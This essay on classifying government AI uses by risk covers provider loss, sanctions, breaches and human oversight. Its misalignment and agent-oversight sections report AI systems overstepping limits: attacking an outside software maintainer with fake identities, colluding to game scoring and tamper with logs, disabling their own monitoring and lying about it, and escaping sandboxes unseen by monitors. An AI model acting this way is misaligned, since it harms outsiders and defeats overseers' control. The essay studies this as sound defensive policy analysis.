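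Anthropic's argument is more relevant to human oversight. Amodei told the Department that his proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail. A government can reasonably insist on making the final decision, but it should still treat a provider's warning as evidence about reliability, because a contract that allows "any lawful use" does not make a model more accurate. If Henderson is right about the pressure on Anthropic's replacement, future contracts will contain fewer limits of this kind, and agencies will have to use the tier to set their own.

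The exclusion did not distinguish between tiers. Hegseth and Amodei disagreed about weapons and surveillance, but health officials and veterans' staff lost Claude too. The D.C. Circuit accepted a "clean break" within the Department because examining every contractor's possible uses would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. That reasoning is fair when a department has to start such a review from nothing in the middle of a dispute. It would be much weaker if contractors already kept a list of their uses and tiers, since officials could then remove Claude from the most sensitive systems first and leave the rest for later. Without such a list, companies may choose the most cautious option. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

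### Foreign orders and sanctions

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court, and the United States sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft denied that it had ever ceased or suspended its services to the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The two accounts agree that Khan lost access, but Microsoft's does not make clear how far the court took part in the decision. Even on Microsoft's account, an official of an international court lost a basic working tool because of one state's sanctions. That October, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's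 office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

Availability figures would not have revealed this problem, because the service kept working for everyone else. A second American provider would have had to obey the same sanctions, and a contract cannot exempt a company from its own country's law. The court needed a provider not subject to American law, or software it could run itself. The EU's proposed level 3 normally excludes foreign-controlled providers for this reason. A self-hosted open-weight model would also keep working after such an order.

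### Security breaches

In 2023 hackers linked to China forged login credentials for Microsoft's email service and read the mail of senior American officials, including the Commerce Secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. A US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

A backup cannot make stolen files secret again. A second provider that holds a live copy of the same data may increase the danger, since hackers then have two places to attack. Self-hosting helps only if the agency protects its servers at least as well as the provider would, which a small council probably cannot do.

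The State Department discovered the intrusion in detailed activity logs, for which it had paid extra. Agencies' contracts should therefore require providers to give them access to such logs and warn them promptly of any breach. Agencies can also send the provider less data. For example, a model that ranks disability claims needs the medical evidence but seldom the claimant's name or address. A manual fallback is useful mainly because it lets the agency disconnect a compromised system at once while engineers investigate.

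### Insolvency

UKCloud, which sold cloud services to British public bodies, went into compulsory liquidation in October 2022. The Official Receiver, a public official who winds up failed companies, kept UKCloud's services running for a time so that customers could move. Not every liquidator will have the money or staff to do that.

A contract can require the provider to leave a copy of its model with a third party, who gives it to the agency if the provider fails. But an agency without the machines and staff to run the copy would do better with a tested second provider. The contract should also require the provider to return or delete the agency's data, so that anyone who buys the failed provider's assets does not also acquire medical files.

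### How long the fallback can last

Manual work seems to help with almost every failure, but it may not help for long enough. Suppose a benefits office receives 2,000 claims a week and its caseworkers can sort 1,500 by hand. After an outage of one working day, they are 100 claims behind. After a removal order that keeps the AI out of use for 180 days, they are almost 13,000 behind, more than six weeks' worth of claims. Manual work is therefore an adequate fallback for an outage but not for an exclusion or a bankruptcy.

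An agency therefore needs to know how long its fallback can last, as well as how quickly it can start. It should compare how long the fallback can last with the time needed to bring a replacement into service. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removal, and the EU's proposed cloud law would allow up to 12 months for a move, so a fallback that lasts two weeks could run out months before a replacement is ready.

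Press office staff can write drafts by hand indefinitely, so the tier need not require a second provider. Benefits office staff can take over in time but cannot keep up manual work, so the office should have a second model already tested on its own claims. An emergency call centre cannot wait for staff to take over, so it needs a second service already running on a separate cloud or on its own machines. For the foreign ministry's cables, keeping the data secret matters much more than having a backup.

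A provider's good record should not lower the tier. Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the Department had identified no supply-chain risk from the company before March 2026. An office that had relied on that record instead of preparing a replacement would have had 180 days to find one.

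## How should the risk of misaligned AI affect the tier?

Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen even when the model is online, unchanged and under contract, and it need not involve anything like malice. In several incidents from 2026, an AI working on an assigned task used a method its operators would have forbidden. Tiers based on intended purpose handle this risk poorly because they rest on the assumption that a system does only what it is meant to do.

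### Purpose and permissions

Suppose a benefits ministry has two AI tools. One reads disability claims and writes advice for caseworkers, who make the decisions. It can open claim files but cannot change them. The other is a coding assistant that helps programmers maintain the software that pays benefits. It can edit and run code, and its login gives it access to the live payments database.

The advice tool would get far more scrutiny under existing rules, because it helps decide who receives benefits. The coding assistant does not evaluate people and matches no obvious entry in Annex III. The Canadian directive would normally not cover it either, because it makes no decisions about clients.

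If each tool acted in unintended ways, the order would reverse. The advice tool could give slanted advice on thousands of claims, which would be serious, but caseworkers would see that advice one claim at a time. The coding assistant could stop every payment overnight or delete the records staff would need to repair the damage.

| Use | Permissions | Tier by purpose | Worst case if the AI does something else |
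|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting press releases | Write in a draft document | Low | A bad draft, which an officer corrects |
| Advising on claims | Read claim files | High | Slanted advice on many claims |
| Maintaining payments software | Edit and run code, open the live database | Low or none | Payments stop for everyone |
| Indexing confidential cables | Read cables, write to the index | Low | Secrets leave the ministry, if the AI can also reach the internet |

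A government could deal with this by rating each use twice and applying the higher result:

tier = max(tier by purpose, tier by permissions)

This is the "high water mark" rule from FIPS 199 again. The ministry could lower the permissions rating by removing the assistant's access to the live database. The lower rating would be justified because, unlike the consultation that earns points in the Canadian questionnaire, this change reduces the damage the assistant can do. The ministry could instead give the assistant a copy of the code and some invented claimants' records, and have a programmer check each change before installing it. The programmer may miss a harmful change, so the use would still belong in a higher tier than press releases.

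Agencies can judge this risk by the access an AI actually has, including what it could reach through other accounts and machines, and ignore more fanciful disasters. Otherwise the rule could push most uses into the top tier, because nearly any AI with an internet connection could do great harm in theory. Many uses also have permissions they do not need, and removing them will often cost an agency less than meeting the duties of a higher tier.

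### Do ordinary security controls already cover this?

A security officer might say none of this is new. Agencies already try to give each account only the access it needs, log what it does, and require a second person to approve changes to important software. Those controls work against criminals, careless staff and faulty programs. Under FIPS 199, agencies already rate a payments database by the damage unauthorised changes could do, whoever makes them.

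A test in July 2026 supports much of this reply. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Each had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' full capability, AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to its model Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

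Ordinary precautions stopped the attempt. The maintainer refused the code, AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But the activity had begun three days before the alert, and AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The test also shows that a model can use a permission for something other than its intended purpose. AISI had allowed internet access so that models could download tools, and did not anticipate that a model would use it to target people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. AISI (2026) has since written that test environments must prevent harm regardless of how models behave, which is roughly what the security officer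 would recommend.

A second incident that month is harder for ordinary controls to handle. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts that two people from the independent evaluator METR and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI investigating. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarises their findings in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly isolated environment, used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they found a general way to cheat. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. METR's August report found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face,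 apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Security plans usually allow for one or two dishonest employees, who need sleep and risk prison, but few allow for 700 accounts that cooperate around the clock. The attempt to tamper with logs also matters, because an agency relies on its logs to find out what went wrong.

In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An agency does not need to know the agents' motive to see that they should not have been able to reach the monitoring. Auditors have long insisted that nobody should control the records of their own work, and the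 same rule should apply to AI.

An AI can also harm an agency that never deployed it. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". No tier for Australia's own uses of AI would have prevented this. The breach is a reason to secure the portal against any attacker, and to require developers by law to report such breaches promptly, since a contract cannot bind a company the agency never hired.

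The security officer is therefore largely right about the remedies, but someone still has to decide to apply them. If a ministry classes its coding assistant as a harmless office tool, programmers may let it use their own logins. A separate rating for permissions would require the ministry to give the assistant its own account, with its own limits.

### Why instructions are a weak safeguard

It would be easier to tell the AI what it must not do. AISI had not specifically told the models to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary. In a follow-up investigation, it tested whether such instructions would have helped.

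Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary that Mythos 5 had made of its progress just before it submitted the malicious code. They inserted up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

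The explicit ban clearly helped, and it might work better in an agency's main instructions than in a summary of earlier work. But it still failed three times in 25, and that 12% failure rate is above the 10% limit for the lowest safety integrity level in a chemical plant. Agencies should give clear instructions but not count them as a safety barrier.

Asking a model about its conduct is also unreliable. When the researchers paused Mythos 5 and asked about the attack, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person, yet it continued when they resumed the task. Six of the seven models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though rewording the question nearly eliminated it for some. A ministry that gets sensible answers about respecting limits in a pre-launch interview has therefore learned little about what the model will do forty steps into a difficult task.

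Mythos 5 often justified its attack by writing, on weak grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited signs of AI coding tools in the project's files, though many real programmers use such tools. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the errors always favoured continuing the task. They suspect that training rewarded such reasoning when it helped a model finish its work, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this. Such reasoning may mislead the people or programs that monitor a model by reading what it writes.

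### What test settings show about government use

The investigators also built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models behaved the same way. Each model had a hacking challenge with a defined target and a record of failed attempts. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
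| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The researchers chose situations likely to provoke the behaviour, so these figures are not failure rates for government offices. Advising on disability claims, for example, doesn't require breaking into anything. The researchers say their findings come from cybersecurity challenges and may not apply elsewhere. The models also ran without their usual filters. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) says of AISI's earlier tests of GPT-6 Astra that the filters would probably have blocked much of what the model did.

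An agency should not rely too heavily on a provider's filters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter for chemical and biological misuse.

A zero in the table, meaning 300 runs without a failure, shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%, by the same calculation that applies to safety trials. Even that assumes the runs were independent, but these repeated each scenario three times. Newer Anthropic models were also more likely to recognise an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or had just behaved well under observation. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate what it would do on a real network, because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated.

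Evidence from outside such tests is thin but somewhat reassuring. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity elsewhere. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four misconfigured cyber tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Most of those transcripts came from the company's own tests and training, so they do not show how often Claude misbehaves when used by a tax office, for example. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a little closer to ordinary work because it assesses the risks from agents used inside four AI developers.

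The tests show that models of the kind governments buy can act this way without anyone telling them to. That is reason enough to ask what an AI could do with its permissions, but the tests are not a basis for estimating how likely a benefits office is to have an incident next year.

METR's review of Anthropic's safety claims gives a further reason for caution. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the "low" rating as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".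 The review was fairly light, as METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though METR says none of its conclusions were changed.

This "low" rating concerns catastrophes, and a week of missing benefit payments would fall far short of one, so an agency should not treat the rating as an assessment of its own use. Limited capability is also a poor long-term safeguard, because developers are working hard to make models more capable. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

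### When many uses share one flaw

So far the question has been what one use could do. But a government may run hundreds of uses on the same model, and a flaw from training would be present in all of them.

Suppose it has 200 such uses, each with a 0.1% chance a year of a serious failure. Both figures are invented. The average number of failures is

200 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year

or one every five years. That average is the same whether each use fails for its own reasons or all fail together. The risks are otherwise very different.

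| | Independent failures | Simultaneous failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 18% | 0.1% |
| Chance of five or more | About 1 in 460,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 200 fail | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

The 18% comes from 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰. If failures are independent, the government will occasionally have a broken service, and can borrow staff from other offices while engineers repair it. If failures are simultaneous, the government will probably see none for decades, and officials may conclude that the model is safe. Then the benefits, tax and licensing services could all fail in the same week, and no office would have staff to spare.

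Real failures would probably fall between these extremes, but even a small shared risk matters. If nine-tenths of each use's risk comes from local causes and one-tenth from a common flaw, the average stays at about 0.2 failures a year, but the chance that all 200 uses fail in the same year is still 1 in 10,000.

Something that reaches every office, such as a model update or a document, could trigger a shared flaw in all of them at once. AI agents can also affect each other. In the UK test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. The agents in the Hugging Face case shared a message board.

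If the 200 uses were split evenly between two models whose flaws were unrelated, the chance of losing all 200 in a year would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The chance of losing at least 100 would double to about 1 in 500, but a government can cover for half its services more easily than for all of them. The flaws may be related, though. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same kinds of conduct in models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a second provider may protect less against misalignment than against an outage.

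An agency that classifies only its own use has no reason to count the other 199 that depend on the same model. A central office would have to keep a list of which uses depend on which model, much as EU financial regulators collect registers of banks' technology contracts. It could then prevent the most critical services from all depending on one model, even where each use would be acceptable by itself.

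### Why independent control is not a cure

A model can be misaligned even when a government runs it on its own servers with its own engineers. The behaviour comes from training, so copying the model's parameters to those servers copies the behaviour too. A European developer's model could have the same kind of flaw as an American one.

Independent control does make it easier to respond to misaligned behaviour. The ministry can disconnect the model from the internet, keep complete records and shut it down without asking anyone. It can also read everything the model writes while it works, whereas some providers show customers only a summary. AISI's investigators described this access as crucial to understanding the July incident.

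But running a downloaded model can also increase the risk, because the provider's filters and monitoring do not come with it. A ministry that does not build its own will be running the model without them, much as AISI did in its test. Freezing the version also has a drawback, since an agency that had frozen Mythos 5 to avoid unexpected changes would have missed whatever improvement produced the drop from 60% to 0.3% in Mythos 5.1.

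The need for independent control should therefore not affect the permissions rating. If the benefits ministry moves its coding assistant from an American cloud to its own servers, it has less reason to fear losing the service, but the move doesn't strengthen the case for giving the assistant access to the live database.

### Reviewing the tier when the model or its permissions change

The same permission allows more harm as models improve. A weak model can use internet access to download tools, and a strong one can also use it to deceive strangers. A tier that was right for last year's model may be too low for this year's, even if the agency has changed nothing else.

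A newer model can be safer or more dangerous than the one it replaces. In AISI's simulations, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, but fell sharply among Anthropic's models after Mythos 5. An agency can't tell from a version number whether a replacement will be safer, so it has to reassess the risk each time it changes models.

Permissions tend to grow in small steps. Programmers might first give the payments assistant a copy of the code, then let it read the live database to investigate a fault, and later let it install minor fixes at night so that they don't have to stay up. Its purpose would still be to help maintain the payments software. The Canadian and US rules on changes to a system already cover changes of scope. They should also cover new permissions, because otherwise officials could argue at each step that nothing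 significant had changed.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes a similar framework. Public bodies would classify each use partly by whether errors can be reversed, and review their arrangements every three or six months. Each review would have to cover model updates, incidents, near misses and changes in how much the AI does by itself. Certain events, such as a worrying pattern of incidents, would automatically trigger tighter controls or suspension. Xavier has not tested the framework in practice. The triggers look more useful than the scheduled reviews, since a provider could replace a model the day after a review.

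Most agencies could not do a full review after every update, because testing a model on enough claims can take years of work. They can instead base the amount of review on what the system is permitted to do. The press office could read a few sample drafts and keep using its system. The payments assistant should work only on the copied code until its new version has passed the ministry's tests. If an update fixes an urgent security hole, the ministry can install it immediately and restore the wider permissions later.

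Agencies also need to control who can change permissions. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring had taken routine instructions as approval. If an AI can edit its own access settings, its tier should reflect all the access it could give itself.

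## Does human oversight work where a tier requires it?

A ministry can put an AI use in the right tier, have a caseworker approve every refusal, and still send out thousands of wrong decisions. Whether the caseworker catches the errors depends partly on working conditions, which oversight rules describe only loosely, and partly on how people treat a machine's advice.

### What an overseer needs

Someone who reviews an AI's output needs time, information, skill, the authority to refuse, and an employer who will not punish refusals. According to an opinion article in FedScoop, a news site on US government technology, a reviewer who lacks several of these can still formally satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement.

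A benefits department might ask a caseworker to check an AI's recommendations to refuse disability claims. The caseworker cannot read a 40-page medical file in a minute. If the screen shows only a score and a summary written by the same AI, the caseworker cannot see what the summary left out. The caseworker also needs to know both benefit law and the mistakes this AI tends to make. If every reversal needs a supervisor's permission, the caseworker will probably ask for fewer reversals.

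Penalties for overriding a system can be informal. A caseworker who follows a wrong score can blame the system, but must answer alone for overriding it and paying a fraudulent claim. A target for cases closed per hour also discourages overrides, because agreeing takes one click while disagreeing takes a written explanation. Kandikatla and Radeljić repeat a related warning from medicine about the "moral crumple zone", where people near an opaque system take the blame for its failures.

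Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to meet some of these conditions, but it sets no minimum time per case and does not expressly protect staff who overrule the system.

### What the experiments found

Researchers distinguish two ways reviewers go wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits what the reviewer already believes, including stereotypes.

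Three experiments in the Netherlands tested for automation bias and for a tendency to accept advice that fits a stereotype. Participants assessed teachers using a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some thought the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 people followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. But these participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

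The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place soon after a childcare benefits scandal had made algorithmic discrimination a national issue, so the officials may have been unusually alert.

Dutch police officers were more selective in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), where they used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these may reject bad advice that seems odd to them, but they may also reject good advice that would correct a prejudice.

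The largest of these studies of professionals, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

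The warning did not help much, as professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Those who worked without AI tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

These professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion. An AI can therefore shift the overall pattern of decisions even when its users often ignore it.

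In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions were right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

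A University of Washington experiment found much stronger deference. In each of four rounds, 528 people recruited online chose three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and names and affiliations signalled their race, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants had no AI advice in the first round. In the later rounds, they received simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

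In a study of AI hiring recommendations, participants followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Even those who rated the AI as poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious bias, but most of it remained.

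The results of the two hiring experiments may differ so much because of the candidates. In the Washington experiment the qualified candidates were equally good, so participants had little besides the AI's recommendation to guide them, while the European professionals saw candidates who differed in education, income and interview scores. If that is the reason, reviewers are least effective in close cases, where agencies probably most want a person's judgement.

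It is difficult to prove that automation bias affected a particular decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people may disagree about the correct outcome, for example when a provider and an employer interpret fairness differently. For now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable proof.

### How many reviewers approval needs

For *N* cases a year, *t* minutes per case and *H* working hours per reviewer, an agency needs:

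reviewers = (*N* × *t*) / (60 × *H*)

An agency that spends ten minutes on each of a million claims a year needs about 104 full-time reviewers, each working 1,600 hours. If it spends 30 seconds per claim, it needs about five. In either case it could truthfully report that a person approves every decision, but 30 seconds is only enough to read a name, a score and a recommendation. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, as quoted by his university's Ford School (2025).

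Staff cuts make the problem worse. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, but would let them run without a person only with minimal privileges, good risk management, an analysis of the department's networks and continuous monitoring.

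Rojas works in IT security, so his remarks are not evidence of how the department makes decisions about, for example, food assistance. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed with him at the same event and favoured keeping people in the loop. He compared handing over control to giving a child a gun, because the giver remains responsible for the consequences.

Rojas at least acknowledged the shortage. If the agency with 104 reviewers lost half of them and kept the same workload, each claim would get five minutes instead of ten, but its paperwork would still describe the same oversight. Agencies should therefore record the time per case as part of the tier's requirements. If that time falls below a set minimum, the agency should reduce the number of cases the AI handles, change the form of oversight or suspend the use.

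### When a reviewer makes results worse

A reviewer can correct the AI's mistakes but can also overturn decisions that were right. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those mistakes and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces the number of errors only if the AI's error rate, *e*, is greater than *f* / (*c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of the AI's mistakes that the reviewer catches and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The table uses an invented reviewer with a *c* of 50% and an *f* of 2%.

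| AI's error rate | Error rate after review | Change per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 32,000 fewer errors |
| 5% | 4.4% | 6,000 fewer errors |
| 1% | 2.5% | 14,800 more errors |

For this reviewer, the break-even point is an error rate of about 3.8%. Below that rate, human review would make the agency's decisions less accurate. In practice the break-even point may be higher, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

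The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but wrongly refusing someone's only income does more harm than paying one invalid claim. An agency can account for this by letting reviewers overturn refusals but not approvals. Reviewers would then sometimes approve an invalid claim, but could not cause a new wrongful refusal.

A reviewer can also add bias to a fair system. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals overrode the fair AI partly because they preferred certain kinds of applicant. An agency should therefore monitor overrides as well as the AI's recommendations. If caseworkers reverse far more refusals for one ethnic group than for another with similar claims, a supervisor should find out why.

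### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021; final version 2022) argues that oversight rules can do harm even when reviewers do their best. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. The first is that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The second is that, by assuming people can, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

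Officials might reject a fully automated system that often misjudges claims based on mental illness, but accept it once a caseworker has to sign each refusal. The model would be no more accurate, and the caseworker might catch few of its mistakes. If a scandal followed, the ministry could blame the caseworker.

Green would replace this with institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Then the public would have to review and approve the justification democratically before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

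Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers, cites people who took over from self-driving cars in danger, child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, and users who spotted chatbots' factual errors. In these cases the overseer could often recognise the error without the AI's help, because the car was visibly in danger or the user already knew the fact, but a wrong eligibility score is seldom obvious. In the researchers' experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The researchers want the law to require tests of oversight, which is similar to the first stage of Green's proposal.

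A stronger reply is that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. *Better together* links human oversight to fairness, understood as accountability and empathy, and notes that the EU's Court of Justice has connected fairness with human intervention. Someone who loses a disability benefit may be owed a conversation with an official who can consider circumstances the form did not cover and who will answer for the decision. This would hold even if officials made as many mistakes as the AI. But it does not justify a 30-second approval by someone the claimant never meets.

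The public review Green proposes can stop a bad system before launch, but it cannot detect that a clerk has later attached the wrong medical report to one person's file, so someone still has to deal with individual cases. Democratic approval would also be slow if an agency had to repeat it whenever a provider changed the model.

Green's two stages would work best as a condition for using a system, with individual review as an additional safeguard. An agency should not use a model that is too inaccurate just because a caseworker reviews its recommendations, and it should have to show that its caseworkers catch errors. It could test this by adding past claims with recommendations known to be wrong to the normal queue, without letting the resulting decisions take effect. If caseworkers caught 25 of 50 errors, the agency could be fairly confident that their true detection rate was between about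 37% and 63%. Such tests only work for claims with a clear right answer, so they would not measure how well caseworkers handle disputed ones.

### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in the time a caseworker needs to read one file, so people usually cannot approve each action. Many organisations therefore use a second AI to monitor the agent's actions and, often, the reasoning the agent writes down as it works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that if the monitor detects something worrying, it can trigger an automatic safeguard or refer it to a person for review.

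This arrangement is becoming less dependable. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) used 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might degrade. In December, the institute reported on its tests of new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

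Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read. According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did this with maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the models tested before it. Recent models are also better at leaving certain content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts.

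AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an AI can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. However, it refused to try in 64% of runs, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

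These findings weaken part of Rojas's plan, since he would rely on continuous monitoring instead of a person. His condition that agents have minimal privileges is less affected, because limits on permissions work whether or not monitoring reveals what the agent is doing.

Monitoring does not remove the staffing problem either. Suppose an agency's AI agents take 200,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them. Checking those 1,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take 83 hours, or a full day's work for more than ten people, every day. If the agency makes the monitor less sensitive to reduce this work, it will miss more real problems.

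### Approval, sampling, appeals and automatic limits

An agency that cannot carefully review every decision before approving it can instead check a random sample, let people appeal, or set automatic limits that stop the system when its behaviour changes sharply. The table compares these methods for a million claims a year, again with invented workloads.

| Method | What it does best | What it misses | Full-time staff |
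|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval of every decision** | Prevents individual errors before they do harm | Errors that look plausible | 104, at ten minutes a claim |
| **Random sample of 5,000** | Measures the error rate | Nearly all individual errors | About 2, at 30 minutes a claim |
| **20,000 appeals** | Corrects wrongful refusals with new evidence | People who do not appeal, and wrongful approvals | 25, at two hours an appeal |
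| **Automatic limits** | Contain sudden failures at any hour | Errors within the limit | A few, to investigate each stop |

If 1% of a million decisions are wrong, a random sample of 5,000 should contain about 50 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. But the other 9,950 or so wrong decisions would go uncorrected. A random sample also contains few people from small groups, so the agency should check extra claims from groups the AI is likely to misjudge. Some checkers should decide each claim before they see the AI's recommendation, so that it cannot influence them.

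Appeals let claimants supply facts missing from the file. But they come after the harm has begun, and the people least able to cope without the money may also be least able to appeal.

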